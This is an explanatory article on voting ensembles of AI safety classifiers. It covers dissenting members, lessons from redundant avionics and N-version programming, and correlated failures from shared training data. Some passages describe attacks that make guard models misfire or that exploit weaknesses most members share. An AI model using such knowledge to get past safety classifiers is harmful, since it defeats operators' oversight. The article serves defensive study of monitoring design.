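# Discarding dissenting members of ensembles of correlated AI classifiers

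## What an ensemble of safety classifiers does, and three ways to discard a dissenter

A safety classifier is an AI model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or harmless, or gives it a harm score. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers alongside the main model, and block or divert whatever the classifiers flag. Many companies run several at once. Classifiers that judge the same input form an ensemble when a fixed rule combines their outputs into one decision. A dissenter is a member of the ensemble whose verdict on an input differs from the majority's.

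An operator can ignore a dissenting classifier, suspend it, or remove it permanently. The right choice depends on why it disagrees and how the others came to agree. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to fail on the same inputs, so four matching verdicts may provide little more evidence than one.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the company's safety classifiers as smaller automated AI systems that detect dangerous requests to its model Claude Fable 5, or harmful outputs from it. When a classifier fires on a biology question, the system sends the question to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the Astra model's own reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If they fire, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the task continues,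 while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A miss (false negative) is a harmful input that it labels harmless, and a false alarm (false positive) is a harmless input that it labels harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that it labels harmless, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it labels harmful. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people.

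Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 because it judged that a single misuse in that field could be catastrophic. This also blocked users with ordinary questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests with the safeguards on, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent.

An operator can trade missed harmful inputs for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold, the harm score above which a classifier flags an input. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. In June 2026 the company trained a new classifier against a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine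 coding and debugging. Later changes went the other way. The August biology update cut diverted requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% drop in false positives for cybersecurity. Part of that second drop comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. An operator can go only so far in this direction, because a model that keeps false alarms down but misses harmful requests is not an effective safety layer (Kaushik, 2026, *HaloGuard 1.0*).

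### Why operators run several, and how the votes combine

The usual argument for running several detectors is that one may catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, observe that people rarely state this reasoning, and that it works only to the extent that the members fail on different inputs. Security writers still recommend layering, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier work that had measured how much the failures of any two safeguards around a language model overlap.

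Saving money is another reason to use several classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, and the second stage combines a probe with a separately trained classifier. These two appear to pick up complementary signals and can be more robust together than alone. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation.

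A cascade leaves little disagreement to settle. If the first stage passes an input, no later stage receives it, and if the first stage flags the input, the second stage's verdict simply replaces the first. Dissent becomes a problem where several members judge the same input in parallel and a rule has to count their votes:

- Majority: flag the input when more than half of the members flag it.
- k-of-n: flag the input when at least k of the n members flag it.
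- Any-member-flags: flag the input when at least one member flags it (k-of-n with k = 1).

Majority voting is common in research. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) uses three classifiers, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and BeaverDam, and counts a response as harmful if at least two of them label it so. OutGuard, the guardrail in *Safe responses matter* (2026), releases a text if more than half of its classifiers vote safe, so a tie blocks the text. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is stricter. The system accepts a result only if all the redundant components agree, and a person can review the rest. For harm classifiers, this comes close to an any-member-flags rule, but with human review instead of an automatic block. CSIRO also notes that the pattern adds running costs and that reaching consensus takes time.

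Which way a member dissents matters as much as how many dissent. When four of five members agree, ignoring the fifth risks a miss if it alone flagged the prompt, and a false alarm if it alone labeled the prompt harmless. Under a rule that flags a prompt whenever any member does, a lone flag always prevails and a lone "harmless" label never does.

A system also need not settle a disagreement by vote. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues tested nine designs, including voting, that let a classifier withhold a doubtful prediction and leave the case to the surrounding system. The main benefit was that many wrong answers were withheld; the number of right answers did not rise much. An operator with a slower check, human or automatic, could run it when the members disagree.

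### Outvoting, suspension and removal

People use "discarding" for acts with quite different consequences. One is outvoting, in which the voting rule automatically overrides a dissenter's verdict on one input but the member stays in the ensemble. The member votes on the next input with its full weight, so there is nothing in the ensemble to undo. But the operator cannot recall a harmful answer once the system has sent it, and can at best find the case later in the logs. Anthropic lists this sort of retroactive analysis among its safety mechanisms.

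Suspension takes a member out of the vote until the operator has tested it, much as some aircraft computers shut out a unit that disagrees. The operator can undo it by letting the member vote again. The natural test is a known-answer test, which uses inputs whose correct labels someone has established without using the ensemble. If the other members supplied the labels, the test would count every disagreement with the majority as an error. A suspended member can keep running in a shadow deployment, where it processes live traffic but its verdicts trigger nothing. Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment to measure the flag rate of their new system. Suspending one member under a 3-of-5 rule immediately leaves four voters, so the operator has to choose whether two flags or three will now suffice.

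Removal takes a member out of the ensemble permanently. Cunningham and colleagues replaced an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses, with a single model that reads each response together with its prompt, after tests found attacks that got past the pair. Even if an operator keeps the old model's files, reinstalling it amounts to adding a new member and testing it from scratch, because the operator will probably have adjusted the thresholds and the voting rule to suit the remaining members. If the removed member was the only one that could detect some kind of harm, the operator will not be able to see the gap from the others' votes.

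Some faults don't require any of these steps. Anthropic kept its over-sensitive biology classifier in service while staff rewrote the list of rules behind its training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful content.

### Where a disagreement can come from

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, study the people and language models that label data for safety. They trace disagreements to three sources: a labeller misunderstands the task or makes mistakes, which quality control helps with; the written policy is open to interpretation, which clearer wording helps with; or labellers hold different values, which deliberation about whose view counts helps with. They object that majority voting treats all three alike. The same objection applies to voting among classifiers, which can also disagree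 because one has malfunctioned or been attacked.

A member may dissent because it is broken. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, includes a separate step for catching models that answer the prompt instead of classifying it. If the surrounding software records such answers as "harmless", the member will dissent on every harmful prompt that the others catch, and its dissent will provide no information about those prompts.

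A classifier can make ordinary errors without malfunctioning. For example, it may flag "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill". XSTest, a benchmark that Kaushik uses, consists largely of such harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. Every member of an ensemble makes some mistakes of this sort, and outvoting exists mainly to keep them from changing the ensemble's verdict.

Sometimes the dissenter is the only member able to detect the harm. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that its Polish-language classifier, which has 124 million parameters, did better on Polish user prompts than every other model in its comparison, including larger multilingual ones. In an ensemble of this classifier and four of those larger models, a lone flag on a threat in Polish slang may well come from the member best able to judge it. On one rule in a test set based on the EU's AI Act, *Poly-Guard*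 (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.789 for LlamaGuard 2 and 0.024 for LlamaGuard 1. F1 combines the share of harmful inputs that a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Three copies of LlamaGuard 1 would outvote LlamaGuard 2 almost every time it correctly flagged a violation of that rule.

Two members can also disagree while each applies its own policy correctly. The harm categories of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reproduces, include specialised financial, medical and legal advice. Those in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) do not. A request for advice on a drug dose could therefore count as harmful for one model and harmless for the other, and testing would not show either to be faulty. Such differences are normal. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) had four language models state their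 own safety rules and found that all four gave the same type of rule in only 5 of 45 harm categories.

Qwen3Guard shows the effect of policy within a single model. Its third label, "controversial", counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest version scores an F1 of 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat the order flips, with 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The model is the same, so much of the difference must come from each benchmark's threshold for labeling content unsafe.

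The input itself can also be ambiguous. Someone may ask for help breaking into a company's server, for example. Anthropic holds that the difference between legitimate and harmful penetration testing of this kind is who is doing it and under what authorisation, and the prompt may reveal neither. Oesterling and colleagues give the milder example of a ban on offensive language that leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. A split vote on inputs like these fairly reflects the ambiguity, and the operator learns more from it about the policy than about any member of the ensemble.

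Attackers can deliberately cause disagreement in an ensemble. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* is about attacks that make guard models misclassify safe inputs as unsafe. Such an attack on one member of an ensemble would make it repeatedly flag safe inputs that the other members pass. An operator who suspends members for frequent dissent would then help the attacker by removing a working classifier.

The reverse case is worse, because an attacker who finds a weakness that most members share can make the majority vote wrongly, leaving the dissenter as the only member still working. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, not all of them classifiers, on shared adversarial prompts. Four of the seven let the model's own response through almost every time. One of their probes separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the attacked prompts because the attack moved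 its score into the range it assigns to harmless text. If the seven had voted on those prompts, the majority would have been wrong very often.

### The running example

The ensemble below is invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Its five members have identical error rates, but members 1 to 4 share training data, while member 5 was trained on separate data.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
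| Share of all inputs that are harmful | 1% |
| Miss rate of each member | 10% of harmful inputs |
| False-alarm rate of each member | 2% of harmless inputs |
| Common cause: members 1 to 4 all miss | 5% of harmful inputs |
| Misses of members 1 to 4 on the other harmful inputs | 5.26% each, independently |
| Misses of member 5 | 10%, independently of the other four |
| False alarms of all five members | independent of one another |

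A common cause is a single fault or gap that makes several members fail together. Here it might be a type of harm that nobody included in the shared training data. The 5.26% figure follows from the other two, because a member of the shared lineage misses the 5% of harmful inputs that the common cause covers plus 5.26% of the remaining 95%, for a total of 10%. The errors of members 1 to 4 are therefore correlated, meaning that they fall on the same inputs more often than independent errors would. The common cause does not affect member 5, which misses 10% of harmful inputs whether or not the common cause covers them.

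The example is more favorable than reality in at least two ways. Classifiers trained on the same data would probably share some false alarms too. Real harmful inputs also vary in difficulty, so even a member trained on separate data tends to miss some of the same ones.

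## How redundant machines exclude a unit that disagrees, and when that fails

Aircraft and launch vehicles carry several copies of their important sensors and computers, and fixed rules determine when the system ignores a copy that disagrees and when it shuts that copy out. These rules long predate voting among AI classifiers, and they are the obvious model for an ensemble like the five members above. They work well when healthy units agree and units fail one at a time.

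### From two units to three

If two computers receive the same input and return different outputs, at least one of them is wrong, but the outputs don't show which, so a two-unit system has to fall back on something safe. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention two such systems from their time. The slat and flap control of the Airbus A310 ran two programs on separate microprocessors and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

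A third unit lets the system keep working when one breaks, because the two healthy units can outvote it. Engineers call this triple modular redundancy. If each unit fails with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three units fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1 this is 2.8%, and for p = 0.01 it is about 0.03%. At p = 0.5 voting is no more reliable than a single unit, and above that it is less reliable. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can also lower a system's reliability, because it adds parts that can fail.

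The formula doesn't account for time. A unit that fails permanently keeps its vote, so if a second unit fails weeks later, the two can outvote the last working one.

### Switching off the unit that disagrees

In 1976 the engineer J. Losq proposed self-purging redundancy. Quintana, Avedillo and Huertas describe the design in *Efficient Realization of a Threshold Voter for Self-Purging Redundancy*. Each of N identical units has a switch that compares the unit's output with the voted output. When the two differ, the switch disconnects the unit, which maintenance staff can then replace while the system runs.

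The best voting threshold is half the number of good units that remain, so it has to fall as units are switched off. The classical circuit implements this with weights. A connected unit that outputs 1 adds 2 to a running sum, a disconnected unit adds 1, and the voter outputs 1 when the sum reaches N. With v votes for 1 and s units switched off, the condition is 2v + s ≥ N, or v ≥ (N − s)/2. Starting from five units, the voter therefore needs three votes when all five are connected, two when four or three are, and one when two are. If 1 stands for "harmful", a 3-of-5 rule becomes 2-of-4 after the first exclusion, and once only two units remain, either can flag an input on its own.

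Suppose that unit A breaks. The other four outvote it, and its switch disconnects it. Then B breaks and is outvoted three to one, and later C breaks and is outvoted two to one. D and E still work correctly, although three of the five units have failed. A fixed majority vote among all five would have gone wrong at the third failure. If D and E then disagree, no majority can show which has broken, so the calculation below treats the system as lost when fewer than two good units remain. It assumes that each unit fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

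| Failed units, out of five | Probability | Fixed majority | Purging, if failures come one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.049% | correct | correct |
| 1 | 32.805% | correct | correct |
| 2 | 7.290% | correct | correct |
| 3 | 0.810% | wrong | correct |
| 4 | 0.045% | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 0.001% | wrong | wrong |

The fixed majority fails 0.86% of the time and the purging system 0.046%, which is about 19 times less often.

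The smaller figure holds only if units fail one at a time and the switches disconnect each failed unit before the next one fails. If three of the five units fail together and output the same wrong bit, the voted output is wrong and the switches disconnect the two good units. A fixed majority would give the same wrong output but would recover if the three failures passed, whereas the purging system has disconnected the units it needs to recover. Failures can also accumulate undetected. A unit stuck at 0 agrees with the others whenever the correct output is 0, so its switch doesn't disconnect it until the correct output is 1, and by then a second unit may be stuck.

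Razavi (1993), in *Self-purging redundancy with automatic threshold adjustment*, replaced Losq's voter with a digital one that lowers its own threshold as failed units are removed. The system tolerates one failure at a time. Razavi recommends it where ageing or stress causes the failures, but not where noise does. A worn-out unit stays broken, so excluding it permanently loses nothing. Noise makes a healthy unit wrong only briefly, but a self-purging switch would still discard it.

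Quintana and colleagues report that engineers seldom use self-purging, mainly because the voter is hard to build. Their own design for five units needs 18 comparators, compared with 59 in the older one. An ensemble of classifiers votes in software, where changing a threshold takes one line of code, so the difficulty of building the voter in hardware doesn't apply and only the assumptions about how units fail still matter.

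### Tolerances, persistence counters and isolation

Computers that run the same program on the same input should return identical bits, but two healthy sensors at different places on an aircraft will give different readings, so a rule for excluding sensors must allow some difference between their readings. *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) specifies such a rule for avionics and uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the voting code follows the specification.

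Let δ be the largest error that a healthy sensor can have. One healthy sensor may read too high and another too low, so their readings can differ by as much as 2δ. Only a gap of more than 2δ proves that at least one of the pair is faulty. To find out which one, the voter counts how many other sensors each one differs from by more than 2δ. Suppose that at most m sensors can be faulty at once. If a sensor differs by more than 2δ from at least m + 1 others, at least one of those others must be healthy, so the sensor itself is faulty. For example, suppose five sensors with m = 2 and δ = 0.5 degrees read 4.1, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8 and 7.0 degrees. The sensor that reads 7.0 differs by more than 1 degree from all four others, so the voter marks it as faulty.

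AP and colleagues prove that a sensor can be off by 3δ without any comparison revealing it, and that the voter needs at least 2m + 1 sensors to be able to classify them all. With four sensors and m = 2, two may read 4 degrees and two may read 8. Either pair could be the faulty one, and the readings alone don't show which, so the voter gives all four the status "maybe".

The voter does not exclude a sensor for a single bad reading, since vibration or cosmic radiation can briefly disturb a healthy one. It keeps a counter for each sensor, adding one in every cycle in which it cannot clear the sensor and resetting the counter to zero as soon as a reading passes. When the counter reaches a set persistence limit, the voter permanently isolates the sensor. If the voter was passing on the disturbed sensor's value, it repeats the last good value in the meantime and attaches that value's age. The counter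 also rises when the voter's result is "maybe", so a two-against-two split that lasted long enough would isolate all four sensors together. In the terms used for classifiers above, a sensor is outvoted and then removed, with no suspension in between.

The proof depends on the designer's assumption that at most m sensors are faulty. Suppose m is 2, but three of the five sensors freeze at 4.5 degrees while the true angle falls to 1.5 degrees and the other two sensors follow it. Each working sensor now differs from m + 1 others, so the voter counts against it each cycle and eventually isolates it, while the three frozen sensors pass every check.

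### Whether separately built units fail separately

How many units can fail at once depends on why they fail. A NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, starts by distinguishing physical wear from design faults. Redundancy makes hardware much more reliable because wear affects each unit independently. A design fault is present in every copy, so it can make them all fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

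One way to make redundant copies less likely to share a fault is to build them differently. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, people working separately each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes the majority output. The expected gain depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version returns 241 true-or-false results. To enter the experiment, a version had to pass 200 random tests, and each version got a different 200 so that no common test set would filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. It counted as a failure if a version crashed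 or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst failed 9,656 of the million tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one version failed.

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
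| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent versions would also sometimes fail together. To calculate how often, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇. The probability that no version fails on a given test is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). A similar calculation gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails, so the probability that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million tests, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on The Shape of Code that reexamines the old data. The observed count of 1,255 exceeds this by 100.51 standard deviations (z), and any z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

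The shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can look at the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

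Voting still reduced failures a great deal. The average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and the average majority of three failed on about 40. Based on the versions' individual failure rates, a majority would have failed on only about 1 in a million if the versions had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of roughly forty.

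### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics' main complaint was that the programming process was casual and the testing inadequate. They argued that rigorous N-version programming would have removed most of the faults before the trial. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as its inventors had published it. Their versions failed less often than those in the Los Angeles experiments that had reported failure rates, and the 200 acceptance tests were in addition to any testing the programmers had done themselves. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find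 the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because the people who write the tests overlook the same things as the programmers.

The critics also said that their own experiments had given different results, and that one team had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. This objection is weaker than it looks because the team counted identical faults in the program text, while a voter goes wrong when versions fail on the same input, which different faults can cause. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the Los Angeles researchers had tested for independence. The NASA-led group did test for it, on 20 versions by programmers from four universities, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached the same conclusion they had.

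Critics also objected to the size of the task, arguing that its six-page specification left little room for diversity. Knight and Leveson answered that the 64-page specification used in Los Angeles prescribed the algorithms, which made the versions more alike.

One of the critics, Mark Joseph, disputed what should count as a failure. He argued that if two of three versions fail but give different wrong outputs, no wrong majority forms, so the system has not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is due. The dispute matters somewhat for a missile program with 241 results, because it can be wrong in many ways. But a classifier that outputs "harmful" or "harmless" can give only one wrong answer for each input, so members that err on the same input always give the same output.

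The critics had a point about generality, which the original paper had already conceded. The result came from programs written for one small problem by students, most of whom had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson claimed only that these programs did not fail independently, and advised against relying on independence where lives are at stake until there was better evidence for it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such systems need.

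In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, each of which wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent (z = 29.20). Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

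Ron and colleagues then tested every possible majority vote of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple. The worst case fell further, from 10,469 failures for a single program to 419 for a triple. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs. Voting had removed the failures unique to one program but left those that several programs shared.

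### Two frozen sensors outvote a working one

The *Interim Report* (2015) by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes the flight of an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so flight computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. This limit falls as the aircraft flies faster.

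According to Airbus, whose analysis the BFU reproduces, the computers compare each of the three values with the mean of all three. If one value deviates from the mean by more than a threshold, the computers reject the unit supplying it. Unless they have rejected unit 1 or 2, they calculate with the values from those two units and use the third only for the comparison.

When two sensors freeze at about the same value, the working sensor is the first to cross this rule's threshold. Suppose both are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the third correctly reports an angle of 1.5 degrees. The mean is 3.5 degrees, so the frozen sensors are 1 degree away from it and the working sensor is 2 degrees away. When two sensors are stuck at the same value, the working sensor is always twice as far from the mean as they are.

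About eight minutes after take-off, sensors 1 and 2 froze at values near 4.5 degrees. This had no effect at first because the stall protection limit was higher, but the limit fell as the aircraft climbed and gained speed. At 08:03:52 the limit was 4.2 degrees, and the angle of attack used by the computers was 0.3 degrees above it. At that moment the crew, who had noticed odd speed indications, disengaged the autopilot. The stall protection took effect at once and the nose dropped. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still descended, at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back.

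The computers rejected the working unit at 08:04:54, about a minute after the descent had begun, so the rejection did not cause the descent. The aircraft descended because the computers were calculating with two frozen values that agreed with each other, and they would have used those values with or without the third unit. By 08:05:20 the aircraft was flying level again at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet lower, but the captain had to keep pulling on the stick to hold it level.

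The rejection misled the people looking for the fault. The aircraft's fault display showed a message about sensor 3. The crew contacted technicians on the ground by text message, who suggested checking the three values and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36. Nothing changed, because the computers were no longer using that unit, and the crew switched it back on. At 08:52, after looking at the values, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and reporting too high an angle. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 might be enough.

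At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2, one of the two units that had passed every comparison. With unit 3 already rejected, the computers had only one accepted unit left and changed to a mode without this stall protection. The captain could stop pulling, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at 09:49. The earlier rejection helped here because the crew had to switch off only one more unit.

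The BFU watched the manufacturer examine all three sensors afterwards and found no damage or contamination that would explain the freezing. A shared weakness still seems likely. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), an order from the European aviation regulator, noted that some makes of sensor, including the one on this aircraft, appeared more susceptible to adverse environmental conditions than a newer make. It required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with the newer make but allowed the old make to stay in the standby position, so aircraft that kept it there no longer had three sensors of the same type. Airbus had already issued an emergency procedure for such cases in December 2014, in which the crew switches off two of the three units without having to work out which sensor is right.

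Two frozen sensors had already played a part in a fatal accident in 2008, during an Airbus A320's end-of-lease check flight near Perpignan, France. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) recounts from the French investigators' final report that maintenance staff had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors, and the water inside two of them froze at altitude. The frozen values kept the stall protection from acting when the aircraft was in danger, whereas those in 2014 set it off when there was no danger. The crew slowed the aircraft to test the protection, which did not respond, and kept slowing until the aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea. All seven people on board died.

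The sensors were only part of the cause. The crew improvised the checks during the flight, and the Flight Safety Foundation lists among the causes their lack of training for such flights and the low altitude at which they tried the slow-speed test. According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, the crew also failed to take the actions needed to recover from the stall. The two cases still show that one shared fault can produce either a false alarm or a miss, depending on the true value when the sensors freeze.

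### A faulty unit and an erring classifier

When members 1 to 4 of the invented ensemble all miss a harmful input because of their common cause, member 5 is in the same position as the A321's working sensor. A self-purging switch would disconnect member 5 because its correct output differs from the majority's. The remedy also carries over to classifiers. The technicians found the fault by examining the values of all three sensors, including the two that agreed, and the closest equivalent for classifiers is a known-answer test of every member.

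The exclusion rules carry over much less well, because classifiers often disagree when none of them has failed. Redundant computers should agree exactly, and redundant sensors should agree within a known tolerance, so when one does not, something has failed. Each member of the invented ensemble flags 2% of harmless inputs by mistake, independently of the others, so all five agree on only 0.98⁵, or about 90%, of harmless inputs. They split on about 31% of harmful inputs and 9.8% of all inputs. Losq's switches would disconnect the first member after about ten inputs on average and leave only two members after about forty, even though every member still worked as well as when it was installed.

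A tolerance does not solve this. AP and colleagues can derive theirs from δ, the largest error of a healthy sensor, because all the sensors measure the same physical quantity in the same unit. A verdict of "harmful" or "harmless" is either right or wrong, so there is no small error to allow for. Harm scores can differ by small amounts, but a 0.7 from one model and a 0.4 from another may represent the same judgement if the models use different scales.

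A persistence counter would keep healthy members in the ensemble, because in the example a member wrongly flags three harmless inputs in a row only about 8 times in a million. But the counter would also miss broken members. An angle of attack changes little from one cycle to the next, so a faulty sensor tends to stay visibly wrong, and each new reading tests the same fault again. Consecutive prompts, however, usually come from different people and are unrelated. A classifier with a gap in its training data misjudges the few prompts that fall into the gap and judges the rest correctly, so its counter keeps resetting to zero.

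Suppose member 1 breaks and labels every input harmless. It then dissents from the majority only on the harmful inputs that the others catch. These make up about 0.9% of traffic, since 99% of inputs are harmless. A healthy member dissents on about 2%, mostly because of false alarms. An operator who excluded the member with the most dissents would therefore remove a healthy member and keep the broken one.

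## How shared training data makes classifiers fail together

Knight and Leveson's programmers shared only a specification, and many of their programs still failed on the same inputs. Classifiers often share much more, including training data. A developer trains a safety classifier on labeled prompts, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. If some labels are wrong in a consistent way, successful training reproduces the error in every classifier that learns from them.

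### Five ways to share an error

Wrong labels are the simplest case. Suppose the people labelling a dataset don't know that a certain slang word means fentanyl. They mark requests to buy it as harmless, and each classifier trained on their labels learns to let such requests through.

A dataset can also lack examples of a kind of harm. One collected before a new type of phone fraud appeared, for instance, contains no scripts for that fraud. Classifiers trained on this dataset may still catch the scripts that resemble older frauds, but they will tend to miss the same unfamiliar ones.

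A misleading cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. Suppose nearly all the harmful prompts in a dataset are blunt one-line demands, while the harmless ones come from polite customer chats. A classifier can score well on this data by detecting politeness, but it will then let through a polite request for help with poisoning someone. Test prompts from the same collection contain the same cue, so testing on them won't reveal the problem.

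Developers can also use a language model, called the teacher, to write the labels. If the teacher labels a request to track someone's phone harmless whenever the writer claims to be a worried spouse, every classifier trained on its labels learns that exception. Collecting new prompts doesn't help if the same teacher labels them. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes using several teachers to counter a related problem, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them.

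Ensemble members can share a pretrained base, the general language model that developers fine-tune to classify harm. If the base model's training data included little Polish text, classifiers built on it may all misread Polish threats, even if developers fine-tuned them on different prompts.

### What a new seed or architecture changes

An operator with only one dataset can still make the members differ by changing the random seed or the architecture. The seed typically sets a network's initial parameters and the order of the training examples, and the architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers. Neither change affects the labels, so neither helps much when the labels contain a consistent mistake.

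| Shared fault | New seed | New architecture, same data | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong labels | Survives | Survives | New labels from people who don't share the misunderstanding |
| Missing kind of harm | Usually survives | Often survives | Examples of that harm |
| Misleading cue | Often survives | May disappear in some members | Examples in which the cue and the label don't match |
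| One teacher's errors | Survives | Survives | Labels from another source |
| Common pretrained base | Survives | Survives if the base stays the same | A different base |

Architecture matters most when the training data contains misleading cues, because networks can then fit the data in several ways. One network may rely on politeness and another on particular words. Random seeds also have some effect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) found that giving each member its own seed made the members' outputs less correlated and the ensemble more accurate.

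### Ensembles trained on deliberately damaged data

In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested how ensembles cope with faulty training data, though with images instead of prompts. They built a tool that mislabels, repeats or deletes randomly chosen examples, and applied it to MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and GTSRB (43 kinds of German traffic sign).

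The researchers damaged the training data by mislabelling or deleting between 10% and 80% of the examples, or by repeating between 10% and 50%. They trained seven networks with different architectures on each damaged dataset, combined them by majority vote, and ran each configuration 20 times. The table gives the ensemble's accuracy in percent, with the best single network's accuracy in brackets.

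| Training data | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98.79 (99.00) | 90.28 (92.77) | 92.40 (94.74) |
| 30% repeated | 98.75 (98.96) | 86.93 (84.57) | 92.02 (93.21) |
| 30% deleted | 98.68 (97.05) | 82.02 (79.35) | 88.26 (86.43) |
| 30% mislabelled | 97.62 (95.29) | 79.93 (72.69) | 91.61 (89.02) |

On undamaged data, the best single network beat the ensemble every time, but with 30% of the examples deleted or mislabelled, the ensemble did better on all three datasets. Voting couldn't make up for heavier damage. With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the ensemble misclassified about 39% of the images that all seven networks had classified correctly after training on clean data.

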